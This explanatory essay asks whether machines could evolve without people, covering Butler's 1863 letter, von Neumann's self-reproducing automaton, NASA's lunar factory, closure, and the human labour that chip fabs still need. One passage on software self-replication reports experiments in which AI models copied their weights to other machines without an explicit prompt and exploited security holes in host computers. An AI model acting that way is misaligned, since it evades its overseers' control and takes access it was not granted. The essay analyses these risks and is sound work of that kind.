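# Could machines evolve without people if chip and robot production were fully automated and networked?

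## What is the argument?

Engineers, biologists, philosophers and novelists have long worked on the idea that machines could evolve without people. In the present version of the idea, factories would make computer chips and robots with no human labour, and a global network would connect the factories and robots. Machines could then build more machines, pass on whatever worked, and keep improving without people upgrading them. The main counterargument is that computer hardware still depends on human engineers, technicians and suppliers, and will for some time.

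A chip is a small piece of silicon with a very large number of microscopic switches, wired together to store and process information. AI programs run on chips, which are made in factories called fabs. The supply chain begins with mining very pure quartz. Companies turn the quartz into thin silicon discs called wafers. The fab then uses light to print circuit patterns on each wafer, a step called lithography, and etches the patterns in. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, typically a jointed arm bolted to a factory floor, that moves parts or tools through a set of motions. People usually bring it the parts and repair it.

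### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. Factories can make chips without people.
2. Robots can make and maintain robots.
3. A network can spread designs and skills to all of these machines.
4. Together the machines need nothing from people, whether for materials, power, transport or repair.
5. The machines' successors differ from one another in ways that they pass on, and that affect how many successors they leave in turn.

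If all five hold, machines could go on multiplying and changing, generation after generation, with no human involvement.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 together amount to full automation, which means production that needs no human work, physical or mental, including repair and supply. If they are true, the machines can keep going and grow in number, but every new machine might be identical to the last without the change that premise 5 supplies. Premise 3 mostly adds speed, since bacteria evolve without a global network. It can also conflict with premise 5, because a network that sends the same best program to every robot removes the differences that selection works on.

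Another route to the conclusion does not need premise 5, because machines that redesign themselves on purpose do not have to wait for useful variants to arise by chance. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, describe a parent machine that intentionally designs a better version of itself. They knew of no serious scientific work on the idea at the time. The two routes can produce different machines, because redesign improves a machine by the designer's standards, while selection favours machines that leave more copies, which need not be cleverer or more useful.

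### Where the objections land

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses most of the problems with the first four premises. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee imagined that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. For example, a few people in Taiwan know the particular setting that a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. She may well be right, but her prediction is about future systems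 and doesn't contradict Lee's description of today's factories.

Robots' limited dexterity and durability are problems for premise 2. Lee doubted that any humanoid robot now on sale can handle objects nearly as well as a person can, and pointed out that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week of use will not earn back what it cost. Cotra suspected that the robots' control programs limit them more than their bodies do.

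Premise 3 is easier to accept, because computers routinely send one another designs and programs. But a network can carry only what a person or sensor has recorded, so tacit knowledge is a problem here too.

Premise 4 is hard to meet because so many jobs are necessary. A mine in Chile needs somebody on site. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl through tight spaces to connect them. Lee expected machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a typical job, with a person hired to do the rest. Such an economy would be far more automated than today's, but premise 4 would still be false.

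Other critics focus on premise 5. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a program that copies its own file exactly produces no variation, and evolution requires variation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts that AI systems undergo a kind of selection and asks who controls their reproduction. People breed for traits they want, which could include docility and obedience. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria and decide what gets copied, and an ecosystem scenario, where copying and selection happen in an open environment outside human control. They disagree with Boudry about how close the ecosystem scenario is.

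The main counterargument, that hardware depends on human engineers, technicians and suppliers, challenges premises 1, 2 and 4 but not premise 5. It concerns the present and near future. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of the same history, Taylor and Dorin judged the barriers to physical self-reproducing machines to be technical and economic rather than theoretical, though they did not expect anyone to overcome them soon. The counterargument therefore supports a delay of unknown length, but does not show that machines could never evolve without people.

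### Copying, replicating, improving, evolving

Writers on this subject often use one word for several different things, which can make the argument look much stronger or weaker than it is.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software | A program puts a working copy of itself on another computer | An AI program copies its files to a rented server |
| Self-replication | A machine, or a set of machines together, makes a working copy of itself | A workshop (imaginary, so far) whose tools turn out a second complete workshop |
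| Self-improvement | Machines deliberately redesign their own software, hardware or successors | A program rewrites its own code to run faster |
| Darwinian evolution | Members of a population vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies because of those traits | Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic |
| Self-sufficiency | AI systems and the industry behind them could keep making more copies if every human died | None exists; it would take mines, power stations, fabs and robots that all ran on unattended |

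The first two rows cause the most confusion. In AI safety, "self-replication" normally refers to software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent copies its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), its application code and the software environment it runs in. AI systems have already done this. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite one experiment in which models copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which they exploited security holes in the host computers.

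A program that copies itself to a rented server, however, has made no hardware. People built the server, supply its electricity and replace its parts when they fail. If those people stop working, the copy stops running, and eventually the original does too. Ten thousand such copies would be a serious problem for whoever runs the servers, but they would not bring premises 1, 2 and 4 any closer to being true.

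Taylor and Dorin require much more. Their self-reproducing machine, which may be an entire manufacturing plant, collects and processes raw materials and makes a copy of itself from them, within some defined range of environments. The last condition matters because reproduction always depends on the environment. Hintze makes the same point about living things. Humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and a virus uses its host's machinery to copy itself, but we still say that both reproduce.

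If a virus's host counts as part of its environment, people could count as part of a machine's environment, and machines that relied on human workers in chip factories might evolve as viruses do. The definition of evolution doesn't rule this out. But such machines would not be evolving without people, so the argument needs premise 4 as a separate premise.

Replication can also happen without evolution, and evolution without self-replication. A weight file that is copied exactly replicates but does not evolve. Engineers who want self-reproducing factories, for use on asteroids for instance, generally try to prevent evolution because they want the thousandth factory to behave like the first. For the second case, Hintze gives the example of bus timetables. Planners often improve them with a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many variants, keeps the best, and varies those again. The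 timetables improve through selection, but the program has to copy them because they cannot copy themselves.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) lists three conditions for natural selection, named after the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in fitness. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three because they rest on different algorithms and data, new ones adapt or learn from old ones, and the more accurate, cheap or self-preserving ones are more likely to replace the rest. Hendrycks says legal systems meet the conditions too. Car designs have also evolved for over a century, although cars don't build other cars. The conditions are therefore fairly easy to satisfy, and they can be met no matter who does the manufacturing.

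Unlike evolution, self-improvement needs neither copies nor a population, since a single program on one computer can repeatedly rewrite itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes language models that rewrite their own source code while running. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also gets better at improving itself, and reports that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. The distinction between redesign and evolution may still be less clear in AI than in biology. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing the *Evolvable AI* paper, noted that AI systems could inherit traits their predecessors had acquired and could improve by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations.

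### Butler's letter

The argument and its main counterargument both appeared in an 1863 letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He titled the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* and published it under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines had developed at a gigantic pace while animals and plants had changed slowly, and that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

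Butler also proposed a mechanism, in which usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In today's terms, this is a breeder scenario. It did not reassure Butler, who thought people would breed machines for their usefulness and end up as the machines' attendants.

Butler himself raised the difficulty that machines need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He asked his readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man had died and all foreign trade had stopped. Many people would die, and he thought machines would fare as badly or worse if mankind vanished. Until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, they remained "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". He would not call this dependence permanent. Machinery was already helping to make machinery,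 and people had every interest in pushing the process further. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of it, and scholars still disagree about whether the letter supported Darwin's theory or mocked it.

Butler and the economist Alfred Marshall soon supplied two of the missing pieces, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler dropped the assumption that a machine must build a copy of itself. He compared a complicated machine to a city or a society, and asked how many machines had not been systematically produced by other machines. Premises 1, 2 and 4 rely on his view that the whole collection of machines reproduces. Around 1867, in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club that was not published until 1994, Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself. Its descendants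 would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, without anyone breeding them. This is the ecosystem form of premise 5.

Mathematical work on the question began in the 1940s with John von Neumann's theory of a self-reproducing machine.

### Bodmer's condition

The geneticist Walter Bodmer returned to the subject in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* (2022), an essay about Wooldridge's history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines*. One section is headed "Could Computers Ever Evolve Without Human Intervention?" Bodmer had studied under R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, and in the 1950s had programmed an early Cambridge computer to simulate the genetics of populations.

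Bodmer argues that there is no life without self-reproduction, and that a system evolves by natural selection if it replicates and if heritable variants can arise in it that differ in their capacity to replicate. He recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He answers in the essay that this cannot happen unless computers learn to make complete copies of themselves without human help and keep getting better at it. He notes that Wooldridge's book uses the term "self-replicate" only once, under the heading of recursive self-improvement. Bodmer writes that such self-improvement could cause problems, but it is not replication.

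He is right about that distinction, since a program that rewrites itself does not increase the number of machines. The first half of his condition is also hard to dispute, because machines wear out and a population that cannot replace its members dies out.

The second half of the argument, that machines must continually improve to succeed us, is less secure. Machines that copied themselves exactly, without improving, could still outlast people for as long as their surroundings suited them. The question in Bodmer's heading was whether machines could evolve, which does require continual improvement, but it isn't obvious that succeeding us requires it too.

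Bodmer then made a stronger claim, that without self-reproduction computers can never be an existential threat unless they set off a nuclear explosion by accident. The exception greatly weakens the claim, because a machine that could kill everyone that way without reproducing might also do so in others. Bodmer himself calls an engineered virus very dangerous, and because a virus reproduces itself, whatever designed it would not need to. Self-reproduction is therefore a good test of whether machines could carry on without people, but a poor test of whether they could harm them.

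### The same test in 2026

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that she hoped would be harder to quibble over than "artificial general intelligence": a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them, which comprises the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if, were every human to die, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". This reverses the roles in Butler's thought experiment about Great Britain and covers premises 1, 2 and 4.

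Cotra argues that the machines would first have to keep themselves running and then multiply. To keep running, they would have to constantly repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and chips. They might multiply for a while with software alone, by turning themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once they can't shrink any further, they would need robots to mine quartz, make wafers, run lithography machines and put up buildings and power stations.

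Unlike Bodmer, Cotra does not include improvement in her definition. She expects that such a population would quickly train far more capable successors, but leaves this out to keep the threshold minimal. The word "indefinitely" still implies some improvement. Ores and energy sources run short, industry heats and pollutes its surroundings, and a population that never changed its methods would eventually meet a shortage it could not overcome. Cotra therefore thinks that lasting growth would require new science. This improvement would not have to be Darwinian, since machines that did research and redesigned their own equipment would satisfy the definition without natural selection among them.

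The definition also depends on how much work people have actually handed over to AI. AI might be capable of running every power station while human crews still ran them. If everybody then died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed, so they might not be self-sufficient despite their abilities. Cotra prefers a definition that depends on this handover because she expects companies to automate the whole chain soon after they can, and she thinks anyone who doubts that really disagrees with her about the future. She also expects a period in which AI does most of the research and robots are everywhere, but people still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody can say for certain whether the machines could manage without them.

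## What must machines make in order to copy themselves?

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose computer design almost every computer still follows, took up self-reproduction because he wanted machines that could grow more complicated over time, as some living things have. Copying alone did not interest him, since a growing crystal does that. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes how he wanted machines that could pass on mutations and do useful work besides reproducing. He outlined a design in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

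### Von Neumann's design

A machine that builds from a plan seems unable to build itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this with four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, which switches the other two on in turn;
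- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, on something like a punched tape.

The description covers the constructor, copier and controller but not itself, so it is finite. Von Neumann imagined the machine floating in a reservoir with a large supply of elementary parts of about a dozen kinds. The controller first starts the constructor, which picks parts out of the reservoir and assembles a second constructor, copier and controller. The controller then has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything its parent had and can repeat the process.

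The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) matches the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA.

The description's double use, as instructions to follow and as data to copy, also explains inheritance. If an accident bends the parent's arm, the description still specifies a straight one, so the offspring's arm will be straight if the parent can still build at all. But if the accident changes the arm's length in the description, the constructor builds an arm of the new length. The copier, which doesn't check what it copies, puts the altered length into the offspring's description, and every later generation inherits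 it.

Von Neumann expected most changes to a self-copying machine's description to be lethal, because they would damage something the machine needs to reproduce. He therefore considered a description that also covers an extra device not needed for reproduction. A change to the part describing that device gives the offspring a different device, but the offspring can still reproduce. Over many generations, the extra devices could become more useful or more elaborate.

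He also thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, so each generation would be simpler than the last. His constructor avoids this because its instructions, not its size, determine what it can build, and longer instructions produce a more complicated machine. In lectures quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he spoke of a critical size above which machines could produce others more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". He never put a number on the critical size, and he described complexity only loosely, as the potential to do things.

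Complexity can rise above the threshold, but it doesn't have to. In the 1960s the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus in a test tube and kept it supplied with the enzyme and building blocks it needed for copying. Freitas and Merkle report that within 70 generations, strands of 220 units had replaced the original strands of 4,500. The short strands copied themselves much faster, but they had lost the genes for making the enzyme and could not survive outside the tube.

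### What the reservoir supplies

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts, and as Taylor and Dorin point out, the design also leaves out fuel and repair. Von Neumann knew that the difficulty of self-copying depends on the choice of parts, and that with complicated enough parts, copying becomes trivial. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, gives the extreme case of a robot that duplicates itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

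Freitas and Merkle accept that the fuse robot replicates, since reproduction always depends on what the surroundings supply, and they set no limit on how elaborate the supplies may be. This seems right as a definition, but it means that the claim "this robot can copy itself" is nearly uninformative unless we also know what supplies the robot needs.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with a real reservoir of parts at the roboticist Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University. Each part is a Truss Link, a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a battery inside and magnetic connectors at its ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then merged. The resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle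 into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

In another run, a robot shed a "dead" link and picked up a replacement. A robot on a raised platform also reached down through a slot and lifted other links so that they could close into a tetrahedron. After the team settled on a layout for this, it worked in three of ten attempts.

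A person steered the robots from a keyboard in all of these runs. Folding up the first tetrahedron took practice, and the team made 37 attempts, moving the obstacle and flattening the carpet as they went. They also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the links received random commands, and no tetrahedron formed. Wyder and colleagues conclude that more runs would eventually have produced one, so that links could "grow" by acting at random. Perhaps they could, but the simulations don't show how long it would take.

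People had made every link from off-the-shelf components costing more than $200, and had built the ramp, the ledge and the obstacle. The robots made no motors, magnets, batteries or electronics. They had no description of themselves to pass on, because the plan for what to build was in the operator's head. The robots repaired themselves and grew using ready-made modules. This could be very useful in a machine far from a workshop, but somebody has to keep making the modules.

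### Closure

Closure measures how much of what a system needs to copy itself it can supply on its own. Freitas and Merkle list three requirements. Matter closure means that the system can carry out every physical step of building a copy, from mining ore to final assembly. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right forms. Information closure means that it can control the whole process. The system also has to make enough of each part quickly enough.

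*Are self replicating machines feasible* requires the factory to make every component of itself and every tool for making those components. The last gaps are hard to close because each new tool has parts of its own, which may need further tools.

According to NASA, this list ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part. For example, a hypothetical factory might start with 1,000 kinds of part. If making each kind requires half a new kind on average, the factory needs 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000 kinds in all. If each requires nine-tenths of a new kind, the total is 10,000.

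Freitas and Merkle argue that United States industry already has complete matter and energy closure. They quote George Friedman's remark that American factories, as a system, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" But American industry depends on imports, including chips from Taiwan. The claim works better for world industry as a whole, which has no outside suppliers.

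World industry makes all of its own machines, but people work in it. Freitas and Merkle answer this objection in a footnote. They say that if medicine abolished ageing, a manufacturing economy could last indefinitely with workers who never had children. They also say that a system which produces its whole structure is self-replicating whether people or machines control it.

The first answer makes the workers last longer, but the factories still need them. The second is a fair point about the word "self-replicating", and the claim holds in a limited sense, since industry evidently needs no material or machine that it cannot make. But for machines to evolve without people, workers must count as an import, much as chips do. Besides controlling the machines, workers carry, fit, clean and repair things, so a factory without them would lose some of its matter closure as well as its information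 closure.

Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, tens of thousands of which copy themselves with nobody in charge, as an example of information closure. But viruses make no hardware, and neither do the AI programs that copy themselves to rented servers. Industry makes hardware but needs people, so none of these is an example of machines making everything they need without people.

Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, made iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines from ore, limestone, coal and rubber supplied by Ford's own mines, quarries and plantations. Freitas and Merkle credit it with almost 100 per cent closure in making cars. But its products were cars, tractors and submarine chasers, and to copy itself it would also have had to make the furnaces, presses and machine tools it used.

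### NASA's lunar factory

The leaders of NASA's 1980 study had meant to avoid full self-replication, which they considered controversial. Freitas and Merkle write that NASA head Robert Frosch insisted on it, and that four participants, including Freitas, formed a team to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon.

In one of NASA's designs, the factory starts as a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Five paving robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up the surrounding soil and take it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section makes parts from basalt, iron and aluminium, and an assembly section puts them together. Mobile robots add the new machines to the factory and repair the old ones. A central computer runs the whole factory, which sits under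 a roof of solar cells.

The seed would be 120 metres across, draw about 1.7 megawatts and, after a year of setting up, make its own weight in new machinery every year. This production rate is a design target. The team assumed it, then checked that its rough estimates of mass and power were consistent with it.

The team calculated closure for chemical elements by working out how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Complete closure took 45 kilograms of soil for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the mix of 84 elements in American industry. Either factory could exceed 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. Because the last few per cent took so much more soil, the team thought it might well be better to make 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. Earlier studies of space factories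 that did not have to copy themselves had arrived at 90 to 96 per cent.

Engineers call the imports "vitamin parts". NASA's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Counting elements is a lenient test, because a factory can have all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip. The team's table of masses tentatively allots three tonnes for making electronics, but its outline of the fabrication section sets electronics aside and describes casting and laser cutting. Chips are at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts because, as Friedman explained, it takes many tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. Chips are also light, so they are among the cheapest things to send to the Moon.

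The team proposed four phases of development towards a working factory. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied subassemblies, and the copy would then have to build another, which the team called the Fertility Test. In the second, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and the like, and would have to make the machines that make its parts. In the fourth, it would start from soil and ore. NASA never funded the programme, and 40 years later the Truss Links were still at something like the first phase, with a human operator.

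### Growth with imported chips

Percentages by mass can overstate how independent a factory is. Suppose a machine makes 99 per cent of itself by mass but imports its chips, and has enough chips in store for 100 copies. The first six doublings use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sets of chips, leaving 64 machines and 37 sets. The seventh doubling needs 64 sets, so growth stops at 101 machines.

The speed of the machines does not change that total. Growth stops during the seventh doubling, whether each doubling takes a year or a day. Machines that made 99.9 per cent of their own mass would reach the same limit if they still could not make the chips. A store of chips ten times as large would allow only about three more doublings.

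Regular deliveries of chips would let the population grow, but not exponentially. With 100 sets of chips a year, it could grow by at most 100 machines a year. If the chips lasted ten years, it could never get much beyond 1,000 machines, because by then every delivery would replace worn-out chips. The chip supplier could also end the population by stopping deliveries, though this would take ten years.

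### A single robot or a whole industry?

In *Toward deep automation* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoid robots are too expensive, clumsy and slow for advanced manufacturing, so he thinks it is wrong to picture self-replication as one humanoid building another. One robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022, about half the price of its weight in gold.

Machines simpler than general-purpose robots do most of the work in mass production. For a product that takes 1,000 movements to make, Drexler compares 1,000 general-purpose robots with a line of 1,000 devices that each make one movement. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

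A device that makes only one movement cannot build a copy of itself, and neither can a production line, because it makes only its product. A second line needs a design, parts made by machine tools, and people or machines to assemble it. The machine tools come from other factories. If Drexler is right about the costs, the whole collection of mines, mills, tools and production lines replicates together. This is close to Butler's view of machines as a society. An industry of specialised machines would probably copy itself far more cheaply than a single robot could, though this does not rule out a self-copying robot.

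Drexler expects AI to take over much of the design of specialised machines, which is now a bottleneck, and expects the need for labour to fall steeply. He does not predict that it will fall to zero, and according to a note to the essay, the process will rely on human labour when needed. He also considers assembling one-off machines among the hardest jobs to automate, and among the least important because it is so rare. That is reasonable if the aim is to cut costs, but for closure a rare job matters as much as a common one, because machines cannot add new production lines without people if only people can assemble them.

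Carl Feynman proposes something much smaller in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre on each side. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall and machine tools a fifth of the usual size, including a lathe, a mill and equipment for making ball bearings and winding motors. It would build a second Autofac in about five weeks from a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

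Feynman starts from an estimate that a machinist needs about a year to build a machine shop. He divides by five because smaller tools finish sooner, divides by four because the robot runs nonstop, and doubles the result because it will be clumsy. He warns that he may have forgotten a machine the process needs. The Autofac exists only as a design.

The Autofac can be small because it doesn't have to make its own chips. Feynman puts its inputs, by weight, at 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics. The electronics arrive in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which the outside economy has to make. Most of the AI that runs the shed is in a data centre, which the Autofac reaches by WiFi, and the AI asks a person for help when it gets stuck. More Autofacs would need more starter packs, and probably more chips in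 the data centre.

Feynman writes that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. One reader replied that an economy without pianos could reproduce itself just as well. That is surely true, and many other things could be left out too, but nobody knows how many. NASA's team had also said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

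Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, with windmills for power and steel mills for material. A steel mill has to be fairly large, because a small mass of molten steel cools too fast, and he guesses that the smallest practical one would supply about 15,000 Autofacs. The metre-wide sheds would therefore have to share mills in large groups to make their own steel. The plan still needs a billion starter packs, weighing roughly a million tonnes in total, from factories elsewhere.

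Another reader thought Feynman had underestimated how much of the total effort goes into the starter pack, and suggested measuring it by price or number of workers instead of weight. Feynman agreed that the parts in the pack are far more valuable per kilogram than the steel.

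## How much human work does making a chip still take?

Nobody has yet made a modern chip without people, so Feynman's billion starter packs would require a large human workforce. Most of those people would never touch a wafer, because machines do nearly all the routine work of moving and processing silicon in a modern fab. People repair the machines, work out why chips fail, build new fabs, and make the equipment and materials that fabs use.

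### From quartz to server

A chip starts as quartz, which is silicon combined with oxygen. Quarry workers blast it loose and dig it out with heavy machinery. A furnace heats the quartz with coal or another source of carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Crews feed the furnace and drain off the molten silicon. The silicon is still far too impure for chips, so a chemical plant turns it into a liquid, distils it, and turns it back into a solid with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Control systems run the distillation, operators supervise it, and maintenance crews look after the pumps and pipes.

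Another machine melts the purified silicon in a crucible, dips a small crystal into it and slowly draws out a much larger one. A computer controls the temperature and the speed. Workers load the crucible, take out the finished crystal and clean the machine. Wire saws slice the crystal into wafers, usually 30 centimetres across, and other machines polish them.

The fab builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. A chemical washes away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts into the uncovered surface. Other machines add metals and insulators, or fire atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*, and a wafer can spend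 months in the fab. Carriers on ceiling rails move the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, so people rarely handle them.

Testing machines press tiny needles onto the contacts of each chip and check how it responds to electrical signals. People write the tests, replace worn needles and look into failures that the software can't diagnose.

Packaging machines cut up the wafer and mount the good chips on a base that connects them to other chips and to a circuit board. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, has fabs in Arizona but does all of its advanced packaging in Asia. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reported in December 2026 that Arizona chips that need advanced packaging therefore have to be sent to Taiwan. Machines then solder the packaged chips to boards. Workers usually fit the boards, cables and cooling pipes into servers and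 install the servers in a data centre.

### Who works in an automated fab

In *Smart robots to make smaller chips*, Vlek (2024) quotes the roboticist Ming Cao as calling chip manufacture "a fully automated process". In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States makes a similar claim about leading fabs, except for maintenance and repair. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because, as the engineer acknowledges, manufacturers don't disclose the details.

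TSMC's experience fits the engineer's description. Each of its plants has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, and software decides which wafers go where because people couldn't manage thousands of orders a day. A TSMC executive recalled that during the pandemic only the equipment engineers had to be in the building. The rest of the staff could work remotely.

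Many of those jobs involve yield, the share of chips that work. Software already makes many of the small adjustments that keep yield high. ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, also sells instruments that measure how accurately each printed layer lines up with the one below. ASML's *Strategic report* explains that its software uses these measurements to correct the settings for each exposure. The software makes these corrections for each wafer, far faster than a person could.

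Tracing a new kind of defect to its cause is harder. In the Samsung engineer's example, a change at step 50 might spoil something at step 350, and simulations don't capture all such interactions. Some faults appear only when the fab is running at full volume. The staff therefore have to process real wafers, examine the failures, change a setting and try again, which has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. The engineer expects AI to speed up the analysis greatly, but a wafer would still take months to get through the fab. TSMC's *YED*, a job notice, advertised for a "yield excellence engineer" to do this work in Arizona, in a department that reduces defects and improves inspection.

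TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87 per cent of them in Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, 2025). That figure includes researchers and managers as well as fab staff. The company's plans for Arizona give a rough idea of how many people an automated plant needs. *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a projection of more than 21,000 jobs once construction is over. TSMC plans 12 fabs and packaging plants there, which would mean about 1,750 jobs per plant if all the jobs were on the site. Some may be with suppliers, and the site will also have a research centre.

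### Repairs, machines and buildings

Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times a second and turns each into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off the EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors, each made of more than 100 very thin layers.

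ASML supports these machines around the clock. Its *Our business strategy* describes how Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona, starts work at seven by reading about faults from the previous 12 hours. When a machine stops, other engineers work on it in the fab while Alameda studies its data remotely. If they cannot fix it, specialists in particular parts of the machine take over. Alameda himself specialises in the system that positions the wafer. The local engineers solve about 95 per cent of problems, and the regional support network helps with the rest.

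ASML also uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, but it says that newer and more complex machines such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise", and its engineers check the AI's conclusions against the laws of physics. This is strong evidence that the work still needs people, since ASML sells AI-assisted support and has little reason to understate what AI can do.

Making the machines takes far more people than repairing them. At the end of 2025 ASML had more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and it says about 80 per cent of its materials and parts came from suppliers. According to the newsletter writer Winston, it delivered 535 systems that year, including 48 EUV machines, and each of the hardest parts has only one qualified supplier. This is a problem for closure because an industry that could copy ASML's own factory but not the factory that polishes its mirrors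 could not make new EUV machines.

Penn writes in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country* that an EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and ships in roughly 40 freight containers. Workers then reassemble it in the customer's fab. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up in the fab.

The fab itself is a huge building project. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) put the cost of a fab for the newest chips at the time at $20 billion. At TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues, contractors first put up the foundations, steel frame and walls, then install the cleanroom with its power supply and pipes, and finally connect each chipmaking machine to the pipes and cables it needs. EMSNow reports that the company can then spend up to a year getting the production lines working.

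Using robots to carry wafers doesn't make a chip plant easier to build. In July 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the number of available construction workers was a physical limit on the company's growth in Arizona, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026).

A running fab also depends on other companies. In Taiwan, TSMC has its own systems for supplying gases, but in Arizona it relies on an outside firm, Linde. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. So even a fab with no staff would need people or machines to keep the gas plant working.

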